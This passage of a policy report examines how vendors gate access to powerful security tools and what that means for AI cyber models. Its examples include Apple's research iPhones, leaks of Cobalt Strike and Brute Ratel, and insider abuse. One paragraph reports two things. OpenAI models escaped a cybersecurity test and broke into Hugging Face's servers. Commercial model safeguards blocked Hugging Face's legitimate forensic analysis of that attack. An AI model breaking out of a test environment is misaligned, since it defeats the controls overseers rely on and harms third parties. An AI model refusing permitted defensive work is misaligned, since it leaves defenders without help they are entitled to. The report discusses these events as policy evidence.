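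Apple announced an official alternative that year. The program opened in July 2020 (MacRumors, *Apple Launches Security Research Device Program*, 2020), and Apple sent out the first phones that December. On a research phone, participants can run any program, set each program's permissions, and change the kernel, the core of the operating system. They can also turn off many protections that nobody can turn off on a customer's phone. Participants can keep working after they install Apple's security patches, which often disable jailbreaks.

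Eligibility depends mostly on past work. Apple requires "a proven track record of success" in finding security flaws in its own products or other modern systems. Applicants must also be adults, live in an eligible country, and not have worked for Apple in the past 12 months. They don't need an employer or a certificate, so a hobbyist who has found serious flaws in Android could qualify. Apple has also lent phones to university teachers for their classes.

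Apple has a limited number of research iPhones each year, so it may turn down applicants who meet every condition. It doesn't describe an appeal process. Refused researchers can still study ordinary iPhones, and Apple considers flaws they find that way for the same bounties.

Apple lends approved researchers the phone for 12 months and can renew the loan. Researchers must keep it on their premises and may not use it as their everyday phone. An organization must name each person who will need access, and Apple must authorize them. Under these rules, Apple knows where each phone should be and who should be using it, but not what they do with it.

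### The dispute over publication

Participants who use the research phone to find, test or confirm a flaw must promptly report it to Apple and any other company whose code contains it. A researcher who discovers a flaw on her own laptop and then checks it on the research phone must therefore report it to Apple. When the program opened, some researchers feared that Apple's rules would in effect govern all their iPhone work, because they could never prove that a discovery had nothing to do with the phone.

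The bigger objection was about publication. Under the 2020 terms, Apple decided when a participant could discuss a flaw but set no deadline for itself. Afifi-Sabet reports in *Apple's new iPhone bug-hunting scheme branded a "poison pill"* that Apple promised to work in good faith to fix each flaw as soon as practical. Critics replied that deadlines are standard because they give companies a reason to hurry.

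Apple's program lost some of the people best able to use it because of these terms. Google's Project Zero, which publishes after 90 days, could not accept them. Its leader, Ben Hawkes, said the restrictions seemed "specifically designed to exclude Project Zero" and others with a 90-day policy, according to Threatpost. The security companies Guardian and ZecOps also planned to stay out, as did axi0mX, who had written a well-known iPhone exploit (Cimpanu, 2020).

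Patrick Wardle, a researcher at the security company Jamf, told Threatpost that the program was still a good step forward because it would make other companies' iPhone apps much easier to analyze. Apple's current rules exclude third-party apps from the program's research, so that benefit may no longer exist. The current public guidelines don't mention a publication date, but they say that people enrolled through an organization must acknowledge their responsibilities. The guidelines don't list all of those responsibilities, so the restriction may still be in the agreement participants accept.

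Apple could ask for these concessions because researchers wanted what it was offering. Project Zero could refuse them because it had other ways to study iPhones, but an independent researcher with less money would have found that harder.

### What the program has found

By August 2023, participants had discovered 130 serious vulnerabilities, according to Apple. In the preceding six months, they had received 37 credits in the CVE catalog. Apple had paid for more than 100 of their reports, with a median award of nearly $18,000 and several awards of $500,000.

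These results are substantial, but they don't show how many of the flaws researchers would have missed without the phones. Apple picks people who are good at finding flaws, and some would have succeeded with a jailbroken phone. The announcement also doesn't give the number of participants, so outsiders can't work out how many flaws each loan helped find.

After Apple recalls a research iPhone, the participant still knows what they learned from it. In 2019, the exploit broker Zerodium publicly offered up to $2 million for the most powerful kind of iPhone exploit, far more than Apple's typical award. A participant who secretly sold a flaw would break the rules, but Apple might never connect the flaw to the phone.

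### Corellium's virtual iPhones

Corellium, an American company founded in 2017, offered researchers similar freedom without Apple's permission. Its software imitates an iPhone on a server, so a researcher can pause the virtual phone, inspect it, and restart it after a crash. Customers could use Corellium's servers or buy equipment to run the software themselves. Corellium vetted customers itself and did not require them to report flaws to Apple.

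Apple sued Corellium for copyright infringement in August 2019 and argued that the company sold its virtual iPhones indiscriminately. A federal judge ruled in December 2020 that the virtual iPhones were fair use and found that Corellium did vet its customers. An appeals court upheld most of the fair use ruling in 2023, and the companies settled later that year.

In 2022, Wired reported on a leaked document of about 500 pages that Apple had apparently prepared for the lawsuit. According to the document, Corellium had offered or sold its product to makers of spyware and hacking tools in Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Russia, and to a Chinese security company with possible government ties. Corellium had also given a trial in 2019 to NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the Pegasus spyware. Governments have used Pegasus against journalists and dissidents.

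Corellium replied that it had given NSO and the Emirati company DarkMatter only trials, limited in time and functions, and that it had rejected both through its vetting process when they asked to buy the full product. The document came from Corellium's opponent in court, so it was not a neutral source, but the two accounts agree that NSO got a trial. Even on Corellium's account, it rejected NSO only after NSO had used the product.

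In 2025, Cellebrite, an Israeli company that sells police forces tools for extracting data from locked phones, agreed to buy Corellium. Security researchers who want Corellium's virtual iPhones therefore depend on Cellebrite's customer checks.

### How Cobalt Strike's makers screened buyers

Cobalt Strike imitates what a skilled intruder does after getting into a network. Red teams use it to control machines inside a client's network from outside, which tests whether the client's staff notice. Raphael Mudge's company, Strategic Cyber, released it in 2012. Fortra, which has owned it since 2020, writes that it "aspires to differ little" from the malware it imitates.

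Fortra's *Request Cobalt Strike Pricing* lists new Cobalt Strike licenses from $3,540 per user per year, sold only to vetted "responsible buyers." Fortra assesses the risk of every order and trial request, considering where the customer is and whether it has a plausible use for the software. US export controls apply to Cobalt Strike, so Fortra checks foreign buyers against sanctions lists and reports export sales to the government. Fortra makes the trial version worse at evading defenses. The full version puts a customer identifier in the files it generates, which may show whose license produced a file found in an attack.

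Strategic Cyber described one case in which the screening worked. The company received a trial request that appeared to come from a detective in a small-town police department. The department was real and its location raised no concern, but the company refused because it couldn't see why the department would need Cobalt Strike. A few days later, an oddly written email arrived from the same address under the name "Minolta Copier". The company concluded that an intruder had taken over the department's printer and was using its email, and called to warn the police. An identity check alone would probably have approved the request.

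Strategic Cyber kept its warning signs secret because an impostor could learn to avoid them. As a result, an honest applicant may not learn why she failed. The company said it would either work with an applicant to resolve its doubts or break off contact, and it did not describe an appeal. A rejected applicant could still do much of the work with Metasploit or Sliver, attack frameworks that anyone can download without vetting.

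MDSec, which makes a competing product called Nighthawk, uses a cruder filter. It sells at least three licenses at a time, which rules out individuals, contractors and one-person firms. MDSec says this makes vetting much easier, since mostly established red teams can afford the product. The three-license minimum also excludes independent researchers whom Apple's test can admit, however strong their records.

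### How criminals got Cobalt Strike

Criminals got Cobalt Strike despite the screening because they didn't have to buy it. Recorded Future, a company that tracks online threats, reported in 2019 that someone had removed the restrictions from the trial version and that unauthorized copies then appeared on dark web marketplaces. MDSec considers trials that customers run on their own computers one of the most likely ways for such a product to leak.

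According to Britain's National Crime Agency, pirated copies had been the "go-to" intrusion tool for criminals since the mid-2010s. Fortra's predecessor had designed the product for professionals, but the free guides and training videos that came with the legal version also made hacking easier for criminals with little money or skill.

Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) linked ransomware associated with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organizations in over 19 countries. Hospitals canceled procedures and delayed chemotherapy. Attackers also used cracked copies against Ireland's health service and the government of Costa Rica, and Microsoft saw hackers acting for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran using cracked copies.

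Fortra has limited power over a copy it didn't sell. The software needs a license file to start, and that file expires, but Fortra's *License Authorization Files* explains that the program contacts the company only when a customer updates it. Fortra can refuse to renew a license, but it can't watch what the customer does or switch off a cracked copy whose license check no longer works. Microsoft says that Fortra has changed the software to block the methods used to crack older versions, which protects new releases but doesn't affect old copies already in circulation.

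### The court order and the police operation

Fortra and its partners could not disable the copies, so they targeted the servers that criminals used to control them. On March 31, 2023, a federal court in New York authorized Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group that healthcare organizations use to share security information, to disrupt these servers. They could notify internet providers and national response teams, which would help take the servers offline and cut attackers off from the machines they had infected. The case included copyright claims because the criminals had altered Microsoft's and Fortra's code.

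The police followed in June 2024, after more than two and a half years of preparation. In a week-long operation, the National Crime Agency led an effort against 690 instances of malicious Cobalt Strike software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and 593 were offline by the end. Police in at least six other countries took part, and security companies shared nearly 1.2 million pieces of technical evidence. The cleanup took all this work even though Cobalt Strike's makers had sold it only to screened customers, and criminals with a copy could still set up new servers.

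In March 2025, Fortra said that the number of unauthorized copies of Cobalt Strike in use had fallen by 80% over two years, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Fortra and its partners had seized more than 200 malicious domains. The average time between finding a malicious server and taking it down had dropped below one week in the United States and below two weeks worldwide.

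Outside counts suggest a less clear decline. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) found that Cobalt Strike accounted for more than half of the control servers it detected for attack tools in 2025, down from about two-thirds in 2024. The number of Cobalt Strike servers fell only slightly, and its share fell partly because the company tracked more tools. These figures include servers that red teams use legally, so they don't refute Fortra's number. Recorded Future attributes the tool's continued use partly to leaked source code, which has been available for years.

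The drop was much steeper in 2026. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) counted 1,110 Cobalt Strike servers in the first half of the year, down 68% from 3,451 in the previous six months. A sharp but brief increase in December 2025, described in Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike*, may have made the earlier number unusually high.

Some attackers may have switched tools. Sliver, a free, open-source tool, rose from 1,904 servers to 3,008 over the same period and took first place among the malware Spamhaus tracks. That increase is less than half of Cobalt Strike's decline, so a move to Sliver can't explain the whole decline. Spamhaus leaves open whether the crackdown or a change in attackers' preferences caused it.

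### Brute Ratel and Shellter

Cobalt Strike spread mainly through cracked copies. Two later products leaked through customers who had passed the vendor's checks.

Chetan Nayak, a former red team specialist, released Brute Ratel in 2020 as an alternative to Cobalt Strike that would be harder for security products to detect. He sold it to businesses after verifying them. In July 2022, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks reported a malicious file containing Brute Ratel that none of 56 antivirus products had recognized.

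Nayak told the news site BleepingComputer that a disgruntled employee of a customer had leaked a license. He identified the customer from information in the file and revoked the license. But Vitali Kremez, who ran the security company AdvIntel, said that former members of the Conti ransomware gang had also obtained licenses by setting up fake American companies. Verifying businesses does not prevent leaks by a dishonest employee of a real company or purchases by a company created only to pass the check. In September 2022, a cracked version of the software began circulating among criminals, and revoking licenses was no longer enough.

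Shellter Elite helps red teams get their programs past antivirus software. In July 2025, Elastic Security Labs reported that criminals had been using it since late April to spread malware that steals passwords. The software's maker, the Shellter Project, confirmed that a company had leaked its copy after recently buying licenses. It identified the customer using samples from Elastic, and said this was the first such incident since it introduced stricter licensing in February 2023.

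The Shellter Project also accused Elastic of being "reckless and unprofessional" for publishing its findings without warning Shellter first. Shellter had been about to release a more capable version, and said the customer who leaked the software would have received it if the release had not been delayed for unrelated reasons. Elastic defended its handling of the case. Shellter had not noticed the leak until someone else found its software in an attack and told it.

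### Copying, recalling and hosting

Apple and the vendors of licensed attack software screened applicants in broadly similar ways, but they had very different options when the wrong person got access. If someone steals a research iPhone, they have only that phone, and Apple knows whose is missing. A leaked copy of Cobalt Strike can be duplicated thousands of times, and the vendor has to ask courts, police and internet providers to remove the servers running it, one at a time. Apple has more control but helps fewer people, because it has to build, ship and keep track of every phone.

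A hosted AI model resembles Apple's research iPhone more than licensed attack software, because it stays on the provider's computers and the provider can withdraw access. Virtual iPhones on Corellium's servers are an even closer match. An AI company can end access without waiting for a device to be returned, and it can see what an approved user asks for, which Apple can't do with a phone on a researcher's desk. It can also offer a trial without giving out software that someone could crack.

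Users can resell access to an AI model by sharing a login and, unlike someone who lends out a phone, keep using it themselves. The provider may see the requests without knowing who is typing them. Closing the account stops misuse only after someone notices it. Since a model can finish a break-in within hours, a provider that reviews suspicious accounts the next morning could be too late.

The similarity disappears if someone steals the model's *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. The thief could then run the model without safeguards or logs, and the provider, like Fortra, would have no way to switch off the copies. Developers of open models accept this loss of control when they publish the weights. The exploits that a hosted model writes also usually lack anything like the customer identifier that helps Fortra trace a license.

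Apple's reporting rule would also be hard for AI providers to adopt. Apple wrote most of the code that its participants examine, so it can use their reports to fix its own product. People who use an AI model for penetration testing mostly examine other companies' systems, often under contracts that keep the results confidential. An AI provider that required them to report every flaw to it would be asking them to break those contracts, and would accumulate unpatched vulnerabilities that attackers would want to steal.

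## Professional credentials and insiders who abused them

The makers of Cobalt Strike and Nighthawk screen their buyers themselves. A company with thousands of applicants can't look as closely at each one, so it may rely on credentials issued by others, such as an exam certificate, a job at an accredited firm or a security clearance. These credentials are fairly good evidence of who people are and what they can do, but much weaker evidence of what they intend. In 2025 and 2026, several people with trusted jobs in the security industry pleaded guilty to serious crimes.

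### What each credential shows

The OSCP, from the training company OffSec, is one of the best-known exam certificates for penetration testers. In a supervised exam, candidates get 23 hours and 45 minutes to break into a few vulnerable machines on a simulated network. OffSec awards the certificate "without prerequisites", so a self-taught hacker with no degree or employer can earn it. The GPEN, a competing certificate from the American body GIAC, also requires a supervised exam.

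The OSCP's identity check is strict. Before the exam, candidates show the supervisor a government photo ID and scan the room with a webcam, which stays on until the end, even during breaks. But OffSec lists no background check among its requirements, so a criminal who uses his real name could apparently pass. The rules also shut out some honest people. The ID must be in English, so someone whose national ID card is in another language may need a passport first. Candidates also need a private room and a fast, stable internet connection, which are harder to find in poor countries.

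OffSec bans AI chatbots as outside help in at least one of its exams. A pass therefore shows what someone can do unaided, but it is little evidence of how well they would supervise an AI agent. Skill of any kind reduces the risk of accidents, such as crashing a hospital's server during a test, but it also lets a dishonest tester do more damage.

CREST, a British nonprofit, certifies individual testers and accredits the companies that employ them. CREST's *Code of Conduct* (2025) covers ethics, clients' interests, responsible reporting and sanctions, and requires consultants to follow their company's procedures. Clients also have a way to complain.

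CHECK, the British government's scheme for testing public bodies and critical infrastructure, requires more. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires all testers to have a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council and at least SC clearance, a level of government vetting. Team leaders need a higher title and must be permanent employees who work for no other CHECK company. According to CREST, people with these titles must also keep a valid technical certificate.

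CHECK regulates the work as well as the people. Before a test, the testing company must agree on the scope with the customer at a meeting that includes "all relevant risk owners", and a named leader is responsible for the team's behavior. In Iowa, where a state body authorized a break-in at a county courthouse, such a meeting might have exposed the disagreement before the test began.

These requirements exclude nearly all hobbyists and teenagers. They also exclude many foreigners, because SC clearance normally requires several years' residence in Britain. Applicants generally need an organization to sponsor them. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* says that NCSC does not sponsor every tester's clearance, so a tester may depend on an employer or customer for sponsorship.

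A security clearance comes closest of these credentials to a test of intent, because the vetting checks for warning signs such as debts and past crimes, but it sometimes fails. The Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison* describes a developer with a Top Secret clearance who worked in the hacking unit of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and went to prison for keeping classified material.

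Freelancers can join bounty pools that require background checks, such as Synack's. Apple and GitHub look for a public record of flaws a researcher has been credited with finding. Outsiders can build one too, but many professional penetration testers can't because their contracts keep their findings confidential. A good record also doesn't show whether a researcher withheld other flaws to sell.

| Credential | Identity | Skill | Employer | Intent | Whom it tends to leave out |
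|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam certificate (OSCP, GPEN) | Yes | Yes | No | No | People who can't afford the exam or meet its ID and equipment rules |
| Company accreditation (CREST, CHECK) | Through the employer | Through staff qualifications | Yes | Conduct rules; CHECK adds clearance | Independent researchers, students |
| Background-checked bounty pool | Yes | Often | No | Past record only | People with convictions or records that are hard to verify |
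| Security clearance | Yes | No | Usually, through a sponsor | Past record and warning signs | Most foreigners, anyone without a sponsor |
| Public record of credited flaws | Not if the researcher uses a pseudonym | Yes | No | Some history of honest reporting | Newcomers, testers bound by confidentiality |

### The CREST exam leak of 2020

An exam is a poor test of skill if candidates know the questions in advance. In August 2020, a large collection of files appeared on GitHub and Dropbox, including documents with the branding of NCC Group, a British security company and CREST member. According to Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data*, CREST first said the collection contained only a small amount of old exam material no longer in use.

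CREST appointed an independent investigator, who interviewed 22 people in confidence. He found content of concern in 25 of around 400 files, according to Muncaster (2021), in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal*. Some were "brain dumps", which candidates had written from memory after an exam. The files related to CCT Inf and CCT App, both among the CREST certificates that CHECK team leaders now hold alongside their titles.

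The investigation found breaches of CREST's code and confidentiality agreements on two occasions between 2012 and 2014. An NCC Group employee had improperly discussed the exams, and another person had made notes based on them. The leak therefore came at least six years after the misconduct, which CREST might never have discovered if the files had stayed private. PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* (2021) reports that nobody established who had posted the files, though Muncaster attributes the posting to NCC Group employees.

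CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible" for its staff and imposed new security and process requirements on it, but decided that the case did not meet the threshold for expulsion. In its response, NCC Group (2021) emphasized the finding that there was no evidence any candidate had gained an unfair advantage. This is only partly reassuring, because a candidate who had studied leaked notes could get the same marks as one who knew the subject, so cheating might not show up in the results.

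CREST also had to investigate one of its own members, NCC Group. The chair of CREST's British branch was a director there but took no part in the inquiry. The investigator had no previous connection with the security industry, but the panel that considered his findings came from CREST's executive, which its member companies elect. In May 2021, CREST said it would keep his full report confidential because people had given him information in confidence. The Register's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021) describes the anger this caused among security professionals, some of whom feared that CREST was burying the scandal. That August, CREST published a final statement with a report of its conclusions.

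CREST's president, Ian Glover, called the response "entirely proportionate". Brian Honan, a security consultant, told Muncaster that the industry had too little accountability for individuals, companies and certification bodies that behave badly. Anyone who accepts these certificates from applicants depends on the issuer to catch cheating and can't easily check how well it does so.

### Incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks

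Companies hit by ransomware often call in incident responders to contain the attack and a negotiator to bargain over the ransom. Ryan Goldberg was an incident responder at Sygnia, and Kevin Martin was a negotiator at DigitalMint, according to The Record's *Cyber incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks given 4-year sentences*. In 2023, they and Angelo Martino, another negotiator, carried out ransomware attacks themselves.

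The three men used BlackCat, ransomware whose developers let other criminals use it for a share of the proceeds. In this case the developers' share was 20%. Goldberg and Martin attacked five companies, according to CyberScoop's *Former incident responders sentenced to 4 years in prison*. One victim paid about $1.2 million in Bitcoin, and the three men split the remaining 80% equally. They also caused a leak of patient data from a doctor's office.

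Goldberg and Martin admitted in December 2025 to conspiring to obstruct commerce by extortion, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. In the spring of 2026, a judge sentenced each to four years in prison. The Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* adds that Goldberg tried to flee and that the FBI tracked him through 10 countries.

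Martino had also betrayed his employer's clients. BlackCat's operators paid him for confidential information about the negotiating positions of five victims, which helped them demand higher ransoms. He pleaded guilty to the same kind of conspiracy in April 2026 and was sentenced to 70 months in prison in July. By then the authorities had seized $10 million of his assets, according to the Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*.

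All three would have passed a check that they worked for a real security company. The Justice Department doesn't mention any certificates, clearances or background checks in its announcements. Martin became Martino's coworker after the conspiracy had begun, but a criminal record check at that point could not have found crimes the police hadn't yet discovered.

Goldberg and Martin did not need security jobs to get the ransomware, since BlackCat's developers supplied it to anyone they accepted, though their professional experience presumably helped. But Martino could sell the clients' secrets only because his employer had trusted him with them.

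### Peter Williams and the stolen exploits

Peter Williams had a background that few applicants to any access program could match. He worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the NSA, from about 2007 to the mid-2010s. His work there included helping to vet technology for classified networks, and he had also served in the air force reserve. He then joined a company that became part of Trenchant, which builds exploits for the American government and its allies and is a subsidiary of the US defense contractor L3Harris. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* does not specify his security clearances, but work like this normally requires one.

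In April 2022, Williams used the name John Taylor to contact Operation Zero, a Russian company that buys and resells exploits. Over the next three years he sold it eight components of Trenchant's hacking tools. The contracts were worth more than $4 million to him, of which he received about $1.3 million.

Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, which protected it from outsiders. Williams had "super user" access to that network and could see all its data and logs. He copied the code to a portable hard drive, moved it to a personal computer, and removed anything that pointed to him or the company, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*.

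In October 2024, the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. Williams had just become general manager, and the company had him oversee the internal investigation. The following February, he told a developer on a video call that the company was suspending him. The company later fired the developer, who said he was "a scapegoat", according to *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025). It suspected him of leaking exploits for the Chrome browser, but he said he worked only on iPhones and had no access to the Chrome exploits. He also said Williams never gave him a reason for his dismissal, which would have made it hard to contest.

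In June 2025, Williams agreed to sell another tool for $500,000, and he sent the code days before he met FBI agents to discuss the theft. At the meeting, he explained how an insider could copy the code without setting off alarms, a method he later admitted using.

That October, Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets. In February 2026, a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The judge also ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and luxury goods. Zero Day reports that the court later ordered him to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million in restitution, less than the $35 million prosecutors had sought.

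The harm is harder to measure. Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were unclassified commercial products and that Williams had chosen those he thought least likely to cause harm. But Williams had no control over the tools once he sold them. US officials say that Operation Zero resold some of them to at least one unauthorized user, and Williams had discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold.

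A background check at hiring could not have uncovered a crime that began years later. His family and lawyer pointed to depression, burnout and money worries. Prosecutors replied that he had earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during the thefts and simply wanted a more luxurious life. On either account, he changed after his employers had decided to trust him. Regular reviews might have revealed his spending, which included more than $718,000 on vacations. Uren expects governments to encourage stricter personnel security at companies like Trenchant, because governments can't realistically do all exploit development themselves.

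Trenchant also let someone with access to all the stolen code oversee the search for the thief, a mistake that has little to do with vetting. As with the HackerOne employee who copied bug reports, the warning came from outside the company.

### A screening example

These cases show that people with good credentials can do great harm, but not how often they do. Calculating a misconduct rate requires the total number of credential holders and an estimate of how many offenders were never caught, and criminal cases provide neither. They also don't provide the rate among similar people without the credential, which is needed to judge whether the credential helps.

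This example uses invented numbers in place of real rates to show how the errors of a screening check add up. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a restricted tool and 1% of them, or 100, are malicious. The check stops 80% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones.

The provider then approves 20 malicious applicants and 9,405 honest ones. The malicious share falls from 1% of applicants to about 0.2% of approved users, but the provider also refuses 495 honest people, about six for every malicious applicant it stops.

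Because most refused applicants are honest, appeals could help a lot. Suppose every refused applicant appeals, and on second review the provider approves 80% of the honest ones and mistakenly approves 10% of the malicious ones. It would then admit 396 more honest users and 8 more malicious ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage one malicious user can do with the tool.

Applicants who lie are only one source of bad users. If criminals steal 0.5% of the 9,425 approved accounts each year, that adds about 47 bad users, more than twice as many as the 20 who lied. The results change with the inputs:

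| Change from the original example | Malicious applicants approved | Honest applicants refused | Accounts stolen in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 495 | 47 |
| 5% of applicants are malicious | 100 | 475 | 46 |
| Stricter check stops 95% of the malicious but refuses 15% of the honest | 5 | 1,485 | 42 |
| Provider halves the theft rate | 20 | 495 | 24 |

The stricter check keeps out 15 more malicious applicants but refuses 990 more honest ones. Halving the theft rate prevents about 24 thefts without refusing any applicants. In this example, a provider would do better to spend its next dollar on login security than on stricter vetting, unless securing logins costs far more.

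That conclusion depends on the share of applicants who are malicious. If it is above about 2.3%, those who get through outnumber the accounts stolen in a year. A more powerful tool would probably attract more malicious applicants, so a provider can't assume the share will stay low.

The example also assumes that each person applies once. If malicious applicants can return under new names, and the check has an independent 80% chance of stopping each attempt, about 49 of the 100 will get in within three attempts. Former Conti members reportedly set up fake companies to buy Brute Ratel, which shows that some criminals will go to this trouble.

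Fast detection can make account theft a smaller problem than the 20 malicious users. If the provider finds and closes stolen accounts after a month on average, criminals will control only about four at any given time, while the malicious users may keep their access all year if they behave carefully.

The example also leaves out honest users who later turn malicious, as Williams apparently did. If one in a thousand did, that would add about nine bad users each year. After three years there would be about 28, more than the 20 malicious applicants the original check missed.

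## Proposals for giving defenders earlier and wider access

Screening helps a provider decide which applicants to trust, but not whom to serve first or how many people should have access. Proposals on those questions range from limiting access to a few selected partners to opening it to almost anyone who passes a check. Much of the disagreement is about how soon attackers will get an equally good model elsewhere. If they will get one soon, restricting access mostly delays defenders.

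### Three approaches to access

*Asymmetry by Design*, a framework for AI developers published in June 2025, is the most detailed of these proposals. It defines differential access as shaping who gets advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. The paper argues that developers mainly consider how a capability could be misused and seldom ask which defenders could safely use it. It also warns of an "offensive overhang", in which defenders go without a capability while hostile states build or steal one.

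| Approach | Suited to | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk capabilities, such as those open models already have | Everyone, with extra help for chosen defenders | Little oversight of misuse |
| Manage Access | Medium-risk and some higher-risk capabilities | Checked users, in tiers | Paperwork slows honest defenders |
| Deny by Default | Capabilities that would give ordinary criminals the power of a state | A select few | Most defenders go without |

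A developer chooses among these options by looking at the model and at the defenders. The suggested scale for the model comes from Britain's AISI and runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (a well-resourced state). Level 3 corresponds to a working professional and level 5 to a moderately resourced state. A model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5.

The framework rates defenders on *maturity* (how secure they are and how well they could adopt the tool) and *criticality* (how much others depend on them). Large, capable companies such as Apple and Microsoft are "Keystone Defenders". Critical organizations with few security staff, such as many energy companies, are "Low-Maturity Critical Actors". These two groups come first, and independent researchers, called "Force Multipliers", come second. Under the framework, independent researchers are also expected to be among the first to lose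 access if a model's capabilities or the risk of misuse rise sharply, because they are numerous and hard to oversee.

One of the framework's four sample schemes is nevertheless for researchers. Classifiers would block exploit requests from most users but allow them from researchers who had proved their identity and accepted closer logging. The framework suggests that governments give one safe harbor to developers who run such a scheme with proper safeguards, and another to the researchers who use it. This is one of the few proposals to combine verified access with legal protection.

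### A rural water utility

Suppose a developer has a model that writes exploits at level 5, and a rural water utility with one part-time IT employee wants to use it. The framework has six steps:

1. *Assess the model.* Level 5 rules out general release and points to Manage Access or Deny by Default.
2. *Set a goal.* "Protect water systems" is too vague to identify anyone. "Stop outsiders from taking control of pumps and chlorine dosing" is specific enough to show who could help.
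3. *Assess the defenders.* The utility is highly critical and has low maturity. It would probably fail the baseline criteria, which include moderate security and a way to monitor how staff use the model.
4. *Choose the approach.* The developer gives managed access to a firm that tests industrial control systems. The utility gets the firm's findings but never touches the model.
5. *Plan the rollout.* The firm gets the model early and serves many utilities, since each is too small to justify its own arrangement.
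6. *Add technical controls.* The firm's staff log in with hardware security keys, and the developer monitors their use. The two have to agree on how much the developer may see, because the logs would describe weaknesses in real water systems.

The third step exposes a tension in the framework, which strongly recommends giving advanced access only to defenders who meet the baseline, yet puts low-maturity organizations in the first priority group. To address this, it proposes serving them through suppliers and security firms.

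An exploit-writing model may also be the wrong tool for the utility. The framework reviews five sets of attacks on infrastructure, and the main problem in all of them was a bad setup rather than a software flaw. In the 2020 attacks on Israeli water systems, for example, the operators had left remote controls exposed with weak logins. A tool that lists every device on the network and spots unexpected connections would probably help the utility more, and a developer could release it far more widely.

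### OpenAI's plans of April and October 2026

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in April, proposes "controlled acceleration" instead of either unrestricted release or confining the strongest models to a few partners. OpenAI would give the best models to trusted defenders at every level, from people securing their own code to companies that protect millions of customers, with stronger vetting and monitoring for more powerful or permissive versions. If risks rose, it could block more requests, cut quotas or move users to a lower tier. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's more cautious stance at the time.

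The plan mainly argues that attackers won't wait for defenders to get access. OpenAI expects advanced cyber capabilities to spread worldwide almost regardless of what American companies do, and notes that criminals can do real harm with mid-tier models. This supports giving defenders access quickly, but it doesn't show that broad access is safe. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in wider access because it sells the models.

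OpenAI's plan and the framework would treat the water utility in much the same way. OpenAI planned to reach small utilities, hospitals and school districts through security vendors and other intermediaries. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* points out that this shifts some of the oversight risk onto those intermediaries. A firm that manages security for 200 utilities has access to all of their systems, so a login stolen from that firm could do more damage than one stolen from a single utility.

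By October, OpenAI's own models had broken into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may favor defenders. It asks governments to give defenders access to advanced AI and to impose security requirements on developers, services that host and run models, and organizations that offer them to users. The April plan mostly covered what OpenAI would do itself. Rules for hosting services could also affect open models, because few people own the hardware to run the largest ones.

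### The case against gating

Gating tends to favor large companies. The framework's Keystone Defenders already have money, expert staff and strong reasons to buy AI tools, and the framework expects the market to meet part of their need without help. It acknowledges that access tiers could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders. It also suggests that a third party could vet applicants, since some may compete with the developer.

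Access restrictions can also hinder defenders in an emergency. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an intruder had broken into its servers. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed that the intruder was its own models, which had escaped from a cybersecurity test conducted with loosened safeguards. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) describes how Hugging Face's team tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The team had to submit the attacker's commands and exploit code to AI models, and the safeguards on commercial models blocked the work. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own computers, and completed the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

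An approved account might have solved this problem, so the incident is better evidence against slow or missing approval than against verifying users. But many victims won't have applied before they are attacked. Ondrejka, whose company sells military planning software and has an interest in the access rules, also concedes that verified access doesn't remove the danger, because intruders steal credentials.

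A third objection is that outsiders can't measure what a restricted model achieves. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that defenders can't safely depend on a few providers for cost, access or the ability to audit results. "Bugonomics" is their word for the economics of finding, proving and fixing flaws. In their model, the cost of each flaw that a maintainer accepts is:

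(generating reports + validating them + preparing fixes + reviewing and releasing them) ÷ (number of reports × share that are real vulnerabilities)

Suppose a model writes 1,000 reports for $10 each and 10% describe real flaws, about the share of reports from Anthropic's scanner that curl confirmed. If labor costs $100 an hour and each report takes two hours to validate, validating all of them costs $200,000. Each real flaw then takes five hours to prepare a fix for and ten hours of review and release work, which adds $150,000. The total is $360,000, or $3,600 per real flaw, and running the model accounts for less than 3% of it.

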